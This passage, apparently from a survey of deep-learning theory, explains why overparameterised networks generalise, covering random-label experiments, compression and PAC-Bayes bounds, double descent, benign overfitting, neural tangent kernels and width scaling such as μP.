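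| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

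Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. Networks could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels, so the networks were learning from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

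Any penalty that depends only on the class of networks, the number of examples and the inputs has the same value for true and random labels. With random labels, Inception's test error is 90 percentage points above its training error, so a valid penalty must be about 0.9 or more. The same penalty applies to the true labels, where the gap was only 14 points. The resulting bound still allows a test error of 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. In the two-class version of the problem, the Rademacher complexity is close to 1.

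Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that means about 102,000 weights. The construction projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, and gives each point a hidden unit that switches on just to the left of the point and stays on to the right. The leftmost point activates only the first unit, so its label determines that unit's output weight. The next point activates the first two units, and since the first weight is already set, its label determines the second, and so on.

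Regularisation does not reliably shrink the class of networks enough to rule out fitting random labels. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, stopped AlexNet from fitting them, but not Inception or the fully connected networks. These networks also generalise without regularisation. Without weight decay or random cropping of the training images, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but guessing would give 0.1%.

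Another classical approach, uniform stability, limits how much replacing one training example can change a learner's predictions. It fails here too, because it is a property of the algorithm alone and so has the same value for true and random labels. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that the experiment shows training can succeed without generalisation, since it works just as well when there is nothing to generalise.

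### The limits of uniform convergence

The bounds for finite classes, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity all rely on uniform convergence: they limit the gap for every hypothesis in a class at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that such bounds can fail even when the class includes only the networks that training produces on typical data. The same failure can occur with a linear classifier, where the reason is easier to see.

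Suppose each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and an input of 1,000,001 numbers. The first number equals y. The other million are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero, and their squares add up to about 200. The learner sees 100 examples, multiplies each input by its label and adds up the results to get its weights. (Up to scale, this is one step of gradient descent from zero.) It classifies a new input by the sign of the weighted sum of the input's numbers.

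The weight of 100 on the first number contributes 100 points towards the correct label of any example. Independent random directions in a million dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the noise in a fresh example adds or subtracts only about 2, and the classifier is practically never wrong. A training example scores about 300 because its own noise is part of the weights and contributes another 200.

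If we reverse the noise in all 100 training examples and keep the labels, each score becomes 100 − 200 = −100, and the classifier gets every example wrong. The noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is as likely to be drawn as the original. So for almost any training set, there is another, equally typical set from which the learner would produce a classifier with a test error near 0% but an error of 100% on the first set. Any uniform bound on the gap between training and test error must therefore be close to 100%, even though this learner generalises almost perfectly.

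Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), also criticises published bounds of this type because they can fail to reflect that generalisation improves with more training data.

The example does not rule out a one-sided uniform bound, which limits only how far test error can exceed training error. Users worry about a gap in that direction, whereas the troublesome classifiers in the example do worse on the sample than on fresh data. The one-sided bound holds here because nearly every classifier the learner produces has a low test error. But proving it that way requires already knowing that the learner generalises.

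*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replies more constructively by applying uniform convergence to a surrogate and then bounding the difference between the surrogate and the learned predictor. The surrogate behaves much like the learned predictor but belongs to a class for which uniform convergence gives a useful bound. One way to build a surrogate is to average out part of the randomness in the training data. In the linear example, averaging over the noise leaves a classifier that uses only the first number. This classifier makes no training errors, belongs to a tiny class, and agrees with the learned classifier on practically every fresh input. This makes uniform convergence usable again, provided that someone can work out which part of the learned predictor is noise.

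### Charging each network for its own description

The union bound for a finite class gives every hypothesis an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ, but the shares need not be equal. Before seeing the data, choose a prior P, which assigns each hypothesis in a countable class a number P(h) ≥ 0 such that the numbers add up to at most 1. Allow h to fail with probability δ · P(h). Hoeffding's inequality then gives every hypothesis its own penalty, and the total chance of failure is still at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

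R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

As before, R(h) is the expected loss on a fresh example, R̂(h) is the average loss on the n training examples, and 1 − δ is the confidence. The loss on a single example must lie in a range of width Δ, which is 1 for error rates. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that the uniform prior P(h) = 1/|H| reduces this bound to the one for finite classes.

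A binary code provides a suitable prior. Suppose that it describes h in ℓ(h) bits and that no codeword is the beginning of another. As in the Solomonoff prior, h gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(h)), and these weights add up to at most 1. With them as the prior, the description-length bound is

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √( (ℓ(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

This bound is close to Solomonoff's theorem, where the total squared error is at most (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) plus a constant. For Δ = 1, squaring the penalty and multiplying by n gives (ln 2 / 2) · ℓ(h) plus a constant. Solomonoff's bound depends on the description length of the source μ rather than that of the hypothesis h that the learner found.

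In the example with 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, a network of a million 32-bit parameters takes 32 million bits to write out in full and has a penalty of 14.9. If someone can encode the network in 5,000 bits, the penalty is √((3,466 + 3) / 100,000) ≈ 0.19, regardless of how many parameters the network has. If the network also makes no training errors, it will be wrong on at most 19% of fresh examples. The penalty drops below 1 at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, which is slightly less than three bits per training example.

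The bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones. Each random CIFAR-10 label carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so 50,000 of them carry about 166,000 bits. Anyone with the images could recover every label from a network that fits the labels perfectly, so the network's description can almost never be much shorter than that. This makes the penalty about 1.07. Zhang and colleagues had written that no precise measure was yet known under which such enormous models are simple. Wilson answers in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that description length is such a measure.

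Wilson also stresses that the bound requires little. The learner need not use the prior, and the prior need not contain the truth; a bad prior only makes the bound loose. To compute the bound, one trains a network by any method, measures its training error, compresses the network and puts the file size into the formula. The one strict condition is that the code used for compression must not depend on the training data.

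### Spreading the prior's cost over many networks

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend this idea from single networks to distributions over networks. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) P is again a prior that does not depend on the data. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, which may depend on the data, and classifies each input with a network drawn at random from Q. A common version of the bound for error rates holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q at once:

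E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ)) / (2n) )

E_Q means the average over networks drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same networks and measures how much Q differs from P.

If Q puts all its weight on one network, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the bound reduces to the earlier one, with a slightly larger confidence term. If Q spreads its weight evenly over 1,024 networks with equal prior probability, the divergence falls by ln 1,024, or ten bits. Wilson explains that if any of these networks would do, the choice among them could encode a different message, so those ten bits need not count towards the divergence.

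With real-valued weights, P can be Gaussian noise with standard deviation s around the weights' starting values, and Q can be the same noise around their trained values. The divergence is then D²/(2s²), where D is the distance between the starting and trained weights. If D = 10 and s = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000, and the penalty for 50,000 examples is 0.22 whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. It is difficult to keep the training error low with noise added to every weight, because this requires the trained weights to lie in a flat region of the loss.

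### The first useful numbers

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks in 2017. They started from a trained network and minimised the bound itself by gradient descent, adjusting the mean and noise level of every weight. On a two-class version of MNIST, the error bounds for networks with hundreds of thousands of weights or more were about 16% to 22%, while the noisy networks' measured test error was about 3%. The method correctly gave a vacuous bound for random labels.

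For harder tasks, researchers turned to compression. In 2019 Wenda Zhou and colleagues proved that a compressed ImageNet classifier would be wrong at most 96.5% of the time, a little better than the 99.9% for guessing. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues made networks compressible from the outset by training them in a small random subspace:

θ = θ₀ + U · v

Here θ₀ is the starting point and U is a fixed random matrix, which a computer can regenerate from a short seed. Only the vector v needs storing, and it has far fewer entries than θ. Lotfi and colleagues rounded those entries to a few distinct values so that they could encode them in a small file.

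Wilson's main example of a tight bound comes from that work. For a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, the error is at most 16.6% with at least 95% probability. This figure depends on using part of the training data to choose the prior and the rest to calculate the bound. With a prior chosen without any data, the bound was about 58%.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), also by Lotfi and colleagues, extended the method to language models, which predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a text. The tokens in a document depend on one another, so the independent examples are whole documents. For a document X of L tokens, the loss is −log₂ p(X) / L, the average number of bits per token. This loss has no upper limit, because a model might assign a probability close to zero to a token that occurs. Mixing a small uniform probability for every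 token into the model's predictions limits the loss. With about 50,000 possible tokens and one tenth of the probability spread evenly over them, the loss cannot exceed about 19 bits per token.

The compression method, SubLoRA, combines the random subspace with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices. LoRA alone gave a vacuous bound on how often the model's top prediction is wrong. With SubLoRA, the bound for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 was about 96%, compared with 99.998% for random guessing. The bound on the loss was about 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing.

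*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) counts tokens instead of documents. It uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality for martingales, which allows each term to depend on the ones before it. A training set has far more tokens than documents, so a model needs much less compression, and the paper obtains non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model in practical use. But the guarantee is narrower than a document-level one. It bounds the average loss when a fresh next token is drawn for each context in the training set, and it does not cover new documents.

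Large models are commonly trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each parameter takes 4 bits, the model's description takes 0.2 bits per training token whatever the model's size, so the penalty stays at about 0.26 of the range of the loss. Marc Finzi and colleagues reported in 2025 that a sharper inequality gives a penalty that shrinks as models grow, because the variance of the loss and the error from rounding the weights both fall.

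### A dimension for each trained network

Compression bounds require a countable class and charge for specifying one exact network. Li and Xu charge for a neighbourhood instead. Let π be a prior over functions, and let B(f, ε) be the set of functions within distance ε of the learned function f, where distance means how much the losses differ. The pointwise dimension of f at resolution ε is ln(1/π(B(f, ε))). Leaving out a small confidence term, their basic theorem is

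gap(f) ≤ C · min over ε of { ε + √( ln(1/π(B(f, ε))) / n ) }

where C is an unspecified constant. A larger neighbourhood has more prior probability and so costs less, but it describes f less accurately.

Nobody can compute this dimension directly for a deep network, because random draws from the prior would almost never land near f. Li and Xu therefore derive an upper limit on it for fully connected networks, which they call the Riemannian Dimension. For each layer, they look at the vectors that it receives as the training inputs pass through the network and count how many directions those vectors effectively occupy. Roughly, the result is

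Σ over layers l of (d_l + d_{l−1}) · r_l

where d_l is the width of layer l, d_{l−1} is the width of the layer before it, and r_l is the effective number of directions, up to logarithmic factors. The term d_{l−1} · r_l is the cost of specifying the directions, and d_l · r_l is the cost of specifying what the layer does with them. Weights that act only on unused directions cost nothing. A layer that connects 4,096 units to another 4,096 has about 17 million weights, but if its inputs occupy only 12 directions, its cost is about 98,000 before the logarithmic factors.

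The theory assumes independent examples, a bounded loss that does not change too fast as the output changes, limited weights, and activation functions that do not magnify differences. The theorem that needs no further conditions uses the average behaviour of the features over the whole source, which nobody can observe. Li and Xu also prove a version that uses only the training sample, but it requires that, for every permitted setting of the weights, the directions seen in the sample capture almost all of what the features do on the source. They leave open whether milder assumptions would guarantee this.

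In their experiments, Li and Xu trained networks of increasing size. These are some of the results for ResNets, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Parameters | Generalisation gap | VC estimate | Riemannian Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 7.5 points | 67 million | 8.8 million |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 7.0 points | 193 million | 10.0 million |
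| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 6.4 points | 651 million | 5.2 million |
| ResNet-110 | 1.72 million | 5.8 points | 2,723 million | 2.6 million |

The Riemannian Dimension falls, apart from one increase, as the networks grow and generalise better, while the VC estimate rises steeply. On MNIST, the Riemannian Dimension also falls, from 64 million to 48 million as the width of most hidden layers increases from 64 to 4,096, but the gap between training and test error fluctuates between 1.6 and 2.2 points without a clear trend.

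The bounds are still vacuous. For ResNet-110, the square root of the dimension divided by the number of examples is √(2,583,000 / 50,000) ≈ 7.2, even if the constant is 1. The claim that the guarantees are "orders of magnitude tighter" holds only against other vacuous bounds. On MNIST, for instance, the norm-based measure that Li and Xu use for comparison is above 10¹⁵.

The measurements are also an imperfect test of the explanation that training compresses the features. The effective number of directions depends on the features, the size of the weights and the chosen resolution. For the input layer, it falls from 384 in ResNet-20 to 0 in ResNet-110, although both networks receive the same images. The decrease at that layer must therefore come from the weights and the resolution, which may also account for some of the decrease in other layers. The theory also does not cover convolutional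 networks such as ResNets, which Li and Xu treat as fully connected in the calculation.

### Wilson's case and the missing half of the explanation

Wilson argues that description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds, whose basic ideas are decades old, explain three supposed mysteries of deep learning. Overparameterised models succeed, models that can fit pure noise still generalise on real data, and test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow, a pattern called double descent. He reproduces all three with simple models and argues that they are not specific to deep learning.

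One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial of degree 150 with the penalty Σ γ^j · w_j², where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1, so that higher powers are penalised more heavily. Among the cubic curves through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the one with the smallest penalty gives 2.14 at x = 3 when all coefficients are penalised equally (γ = 1). With γ = 10 it gives 2.94, close to the value of 3 on the straight line through the points. If the data are noise, the degree-150 polynomial can still use its high powers to fit every point. Such a penalty favours some solutions without excluding any, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.

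Wilson is right that the random-label experiment refutes only explanations based on capacity alone, not the rest of statistical theory. But when Zhang and colleagues published their results, that theory had not yet produced useful numerical bounds for deep networks. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds came a year later. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. He thinks neural networks differ from most other models in their ability to learn their own measures of similarity, and he calls it an open question why larger models end up more compressible.

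Under a description-length bound, a network that fits the training data and has a short description will probably do well on fresh examples. To find out whether a network meets these conditions, someone has to train it and then compress it. The bound then shows that the network will probably generalise, but it doesn't explain why training found a compressible network, which is a large part of the problem. Li and Xu object to PAC-Bayes bounds on similar grounds, saying that these bounds largely treat the network as a black box and do not show how its architecture and features affect generalisation.

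Testing a finished network on fresh examples is a better way to certify it than these bounds, which often exceed its error rate many times over. The bounds are useful mainly for explaining why networks generalise, but they leave part of this unexplained. They do not depend on whether architectures favour simple functions, or on whether simple solutions take up more of the parameter space in larger models. Wilson gives evidence for both claims, which supplies some of the missing explanation. Someone who wants to predict what a learner will do before running it needs this missing part most.

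A classifier can also generalise well without having a short description. The linear classifier with a million noise weights is almost never wrong, yet those weights have no short exact description. To certify it, one would first have to discard them, which replaces the classifier with its surrogate. A network that nobody has managed to compress may therefore generalise badly, or may generalise well and contain a lot of harmless noise, and one cannot tell from the bound which is true.

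## Linear models, kernels and very wide networks

For linear regression, theorists can calculate the expected test error before training, even when the model has more parameters than training examples. The same mathematics describes very wide neural networks if their internal features hardly change during training.

### Regression with more coefficients than examples

Linear regression predicts an output y as a weighted sum of p features. Suppose there are n training examples, and the true relation is also a weighted sum, with coefficients β, plus random noise of variance s². If p is smaller than n, one set of coefficients minimises the squared training error. If p is larger, infinitely many sets fit every example exactly, just as infinitely many cubic curves pass through three points. The standard choice is the set with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared coefficients.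 Gradient descent starting from zero also converges to this set.

In *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019), Belkin, Hsu and Xu calculated the expected test error when the features are independent standard Gaussians. If the model includes every relevant feature, and we leave out the noise in the test outputs themselves, the error is

s² · p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2

s² · n/(p − n − 1) + ‖β‖² · (1 − n/p) for p ≥ n + 2

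For p between n − 1 and n + 1 it is infinite. The terms with s² are the variance, the error from fitting noise in the training outputs. The term with ‖β‖², the sum of the squared true coefficients, is the bias, which would remain even without noise. The bias arises because the smallest-norm solution has no component in directions orthogonal to the training inputs. The n inputs span an n-dimensional subspace, which on average contains a fraction n/p of the squared length of β.

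The following values are for n = 100, s² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 1:

| p | Variance | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 11.11 | 0.09 | 11.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

The error rises steeply as p approaches n and falls again beyond it. At p = n there is only one way to fit the examples, and it may require huge coefficients. With more features, the learner can spread the noise over many small coefficients. Suppose a single example has noise of 1 and all its features equal 1. A model with one feature needs a coefficient of 1 to fit that noise. A model with 100 features can use coefficients of 0.01, whose squares add up to 0.01, so the noise has much less effect on new predictions.

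Falling variance doesn't by itself make large models good. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1 here, slightly lower than the error of the model with 1,000 features. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that when p and n are both large, the lowest error in this setting always occurs where p is less than n. It also shows that well-tuned ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, beats the smallest-norm fit.

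Extra features help more when a small model leaves out something relevant. Belkin and colleagues consider 100 relevant features, 40 examples, ‖β‖² = 1 and s² = 0.04, with a model that uses p of the features chosen at random. The features it leaves out act as additional noise. Their formula gives an expected error, including the noise in the test outputs, of 1.04 for no features, 1.72 for 20, 3.04 for 50, and 0.67 for all 100. The largest model is best, although it has two and a half times as many coefficients as examples. But if someone could add the features in order of importance, the best model would have at most 40 features.

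Large models may also do well on real data because many features can be noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities, as neighbouring pixels often are. Each new feature then helps to average out the noise. In a model of such data, Hastie and colleagues found that the error can keep falling as p grows beyond n, and that with many features the best ridge penalty is zero.

### Double descent in experiments

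Mikhail Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They fitted linear models to 10,000 MNIST digits, using random waves as features. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify digits at all, then fell below the best value for any smaller model as more features were added. The norm of the coefficients peaked at the same place and then declined. For a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, test error peaked near 40,000 parameters (only about 50 hidden units), or one parameter for each combination of example and class.

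Their explanation is that a richer class of functions contains smoother functions that fit the data, and the smallest-norm rule selects one of them. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists earlier reports of the peak, including a theoretical analysis by Manfred Opper and colleagues, which Wilson places about three decades before Belkin's paper.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the pattern in modern networks. They trained ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data, after replacing 15% of the labels with random ones. Test error peaked at the width where the network could only just fit the training set. With clean labels, the peak flattened into a plateau on CIFAR-10 but still appeared on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

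Nakkiran and colleagues proposed that the important quantity is effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training increases this number, so a single large network can pass through the peak in test error during training, with its error falling, rising and falling again. More data can also raise test error by moving the peak to larger models. Some translation models had a higher test loss when trained on 4.5 times as many sentences. They call their hypothesis informal because they chose the threshold for "almost no error" by rule of thumb and don't know how wide the region around the peak should be.

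Practitioners may rarely see double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that early stopping and other common forms of regularisation may be why. Double descent therefore helps theorists mainly by showing that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity.

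### Counting parameters differently

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that double descent comes partly from what researchers plot on the horizontal axis. Belkin's experiment with decision trees adds parameters first by growing more leaves on a single tree and then, once that tree can grow no further, by averaging more trees. On separate plots, extra leaves give the textbook U-shaped error curve or a simple decline, and extra trees only reduce the error. Joining the two curves produces the double descent, and starting to add trees earlier moves the peak.

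Linear regression contains a hidden switch of the same kind. When p exceeds n, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to a model with n coefficients, fitted to n combinations of the features. Adding more features improves these combinations without adding coefficients. Curth and colleagues could move the peak, remove it or produce several by changing when they stopped adding coefficients and began adding surplus features.

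They also propose a different way to count parameters. Many learners, including these, predict a weighted sum of the training outputs, Σ sᵢ(x) · yᵢ. The effective number of parameters is n times the average of Σ sᵢ(x)² over the inputs of interest. For a learner that averages the k nearest examples, it equals n/k. Plotting test error against this number, measured on test inputs, turns the double-descent curves back into U shapes.

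The effective number of parameters is closely related to the error it is used to explain, because noise of variance s² in the training outputs adds s² · Σ sᵢ(x)² to the expected squared error at x. In the Gaussian example, this number is the variance multiplied by n/s², or about 102, 1,000, 1,111 and 11 for the four rows of the table, and as expected it peaks where the error does. The decomposition into separate ways of adding parameters is the stronger part of the argument. Curth and colleagues limit both parts to methods other than deep learning and leave the case of deep networks open.

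### When fitting noise does no harm

In the Gaussian example all features have the same variance, so a model large enough to spread the noise thinly also loses most of the signal. With unequal variances the learner can avoid this trade-off. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, and choose the number κ so that

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n

For many inputs with large n, λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) is approximately the fraction of the true coefficient in direction i that the smallest-norm fit recovers. The fractions add up to n, as if each example paid for one coefficient. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) starts from a standard approximation for the error due to noise:

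V = s² · D/(n − D), where D = Σ (λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ))²

With 1,000 examples, ten strong directions of variance 1 and a million weak ones of variance 10⁻⁶, κ is about 0.001. The fit recovers 99.9% of each strong coefficient and 0.1% of each weak one, and V is about 0.011 · s². The model fits every noisy output exactly, but almost all the noise goes into weak directions that barely affect a new prediction. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, whose inputs have one informative number and a million noise numbers, works in much the same way.

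Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved when this happens in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019). After removing the k strongest directions, define two measures of how many directions remain:

r_k = (Σ λᵢ)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ λᵢ)²/Σ λᵢ², with all sums over i > k

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The expected error due to noise is then, up to constant factors,

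s² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

Overfitting is benign if both this error and the bias go to zero as n grows. There must therefore be far fewer than n strong directions and far more than n weak directions of similar variance. To guarantee a small bias, the theorem also requires r₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance, to be small compared with n. In the example, k* is 10 and R is a million, so the noise term is 0.01 + 0.001, and r₀ is 11. The Gaussian model with equal variances fails the condition on r₀, because there r₀ = p, which exceeds n.

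Among infinite sequences of variances that decrease like 1/(i^α · ln^β i), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 satisfy these conditions. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* shows that a change of less than 1/n in the covariance matrix can turn benign overfitting into tempered overfitting, where noise does lasting but limited damage. In the example, raising the variance of 1,000 weak directions from 0.000001 to 0.0009 increases V from about 0.011 · s² to 0.16 · s². Image networks seem closer to the tempered case, since test error rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues randomised more of the CIFAR-10 labels.

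### From a network to a kernel

A kernel method predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Smallest-norm regression is an example. If φ(x) is the list of features of x, the similarity of two inputs is K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′), and the prediction is

f(x) = Σ aᵢ · K(x, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training examples and the numbers aᵢ are chosen to fit them. The features enter only through K, so there can be infinitely many of them.

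In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that training an extremely wide neural network amounts to kernel regression. One hidden layer with m units is enough to see why:

f(x; θ) = (1/√m) · Σ aⱼ · g(wⱼ · x)

The parameters θ are the weights aⱼ and wⱼ, and g is the fixed nonlinear function. The weights start as random numbers about 1 in size. The m terms have random signs, so their sum is about √m in size, and dividing by √m keeps the initial output at about 1.

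The derivation begins by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This is linear regression in which the unknown coefficients are the changes in the weights. The features of x are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the output.

The approximation improves as m grows. Changing one weight by a small amount changes the output by roughly 1/√m times that amount. Training can change the output by about 1 by moving every weight about 1/√m in the useful direction, because m effects of size 1/m add up to 1. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by only about 0.01, so the gradient at the end of training is nearly the same as at the start.

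Gradient descent on the linear model selects the smallest change in the weights that fits the data. The trained network therefore performs kernel regression (with a correction for its initial output, unless that is zero), using the neural tangent kernel

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This kernel is an average over m random units. As m grows, the randomness averages out and K approaches a fixed function that depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights.

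### The order in which patterns are learned

If the network takes very small steps on the squared error, the vector r of its errors on the training examples changes at the rate

dr/dt = −K · r

where K is now the table of similarities between training inputs. Consider two inputs whose similarity to themselves is 1 and to each other 0.9. Any pair of errors is a combination of a common part, equal on both inputs, and a difference, with opposite signs. K multiplies the common part by 1.9 and the difference by 0.1, so they shrink like e^(−1.9t) and e^(−0.1t). At t = 2 only 2% of the common error remains, but 82% of the difference. The network quickly learns what similar inputs have in common and only slowly learns to tell them apart.

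The eigenvectors of K are patterns that K only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. The error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt). For ordinary fully connected networks, slowly varying patterns have large eigenvalues and rapidly oscillating ones have small eigenvalues, so the network learns smooth structure first.

The network also learns patterns in this order as the amount of data grows. The formulas for κ and the recovered fractions still apply if the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel over the whole distribution of inputs. As n grows, κ falls, and the network learns the patterns whose eigenvalues are well above κ. Simon and colleagues report that this theory accurately predicts the average test error of linearised networks. The theory requires a description of the input distribution and the target function but, unlike a compression bound, does not require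 a trained network.

A very wide network's architecture affects how well it generalises through the kernel. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, analyses infinitely wide convolutional networks, whose kernels compare small patches of the input. When the target depends only on local patches, these networks adapt to their size and don't need the enormous amount of data that high-dimensional inputs usually require.

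### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

As the width grows, the change that training makes to each hidden unit's response to an input goes to zero. The network's output still changes, but its features stay as random as they were at the start.

Kernel regression can use data very inefficiently. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 independent random signs, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The kernel of a fully connected network gives the products of all 499,500 possible pairs the same eigenvalue. The fractions that kernel regression recovers, summed over all patterns, equal the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, it therefore recovers on average at most 10,000/499,500, or 2%, of the target. It cannot favour the relevant pair, because the kernel does not depend on the outputs.

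A network that can change its features can learn this target from far fewer examples. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2023 that stochastic gradient descent on a two-layer network learns it from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than the number of input variables. With a fixed kernel, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of input variables.

The difference is smaller on ordinary images, but still noticeable. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about six percentage points below the corresponding finite network without batch normalisation or similar additions. A fixed kernel therefore accounts for much of these networks' performance. It may also describe some later stages of training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further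 training of a finished language model on a new task, stays close to the linear approximation.

### Infinite width with changing features

Features can change at infinite width if the factor in the network's formula is 1/m instead of 1/√m. Each weight then has an effect of about 1/m on the output, so the weights have to move by about 1, rather than 1/√m, to change the output by 1. The network's output starts close to zero, and the hidden units move substantially during training. Theorists call this mean-field theory because they can track the distribution of the units instead of each one. They call training with nearly fixed features "lazy" and training with changing features "rich".

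The output scale has the same effect at finite width. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 units learns to imitate a network with three. The architecture and data stay the same, and only the output multiplier changes. With a multiplier of 30, the loss falls while the weights hardly move. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the directions of the three target units.

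For deeper networks, Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out in 2021 how to scale each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that features change as much as possible without the numbers exploding. They called the result the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. With Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, μP makes the learning rate of the hidden layers inversely proportional to their width.

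In practice, this should let engineers tune hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, on a small network and reuse them on a large one. Under ordinary scaling, the best value of one such setting, the learning rate, changes as a network gets wider. But if a small and a large network both approximate the same infinitely wide one, the same settings should suit both. Yang, Hu and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had tuned a 40-million-parameter language model and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion parameters. The larger model beat the published scores of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as training the larger model once.

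In 2024 Katie Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters and found that several parametrisations besides μP, including the standard one, transfer if each layer has a suitable learning rate. One of their learning-rate rules for the standard parametrisation outperformed μP. Transfer therefore does not show that μP is the uniquely correct description, but the experiments support the weaker claim that networks of different widths can behave like versions of one system.

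### Networks of finite width

Real networks are finite, so the usefulness of these limits depends on how closely they approximate real networks. The Discretization Hypothesis is Simon and colleagues' name for a widespread belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. If the hypothesis is right, finite size saves computation but generally makes performance worse. Finding a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute it. As of 2026, nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it.

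Some special cases now have proofs. In 2025 Soufiane Hayou proved that, in deep linear networks, the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant as the width grows under μP, but not under standard scaling. Deep linear networks have no nonlinear functions between layers, so they are still far from transformers. Also in 2025, Glasgow and colleagues studied two-layer networks trained on targets that depend on a single direction of the input. They showed that a finite network stays close to the mean-field limit throughout training when its number of units is polynomial in the input dimension. Earlier bounds on the difference between the finite network and the limit could grow exponentially with training time.

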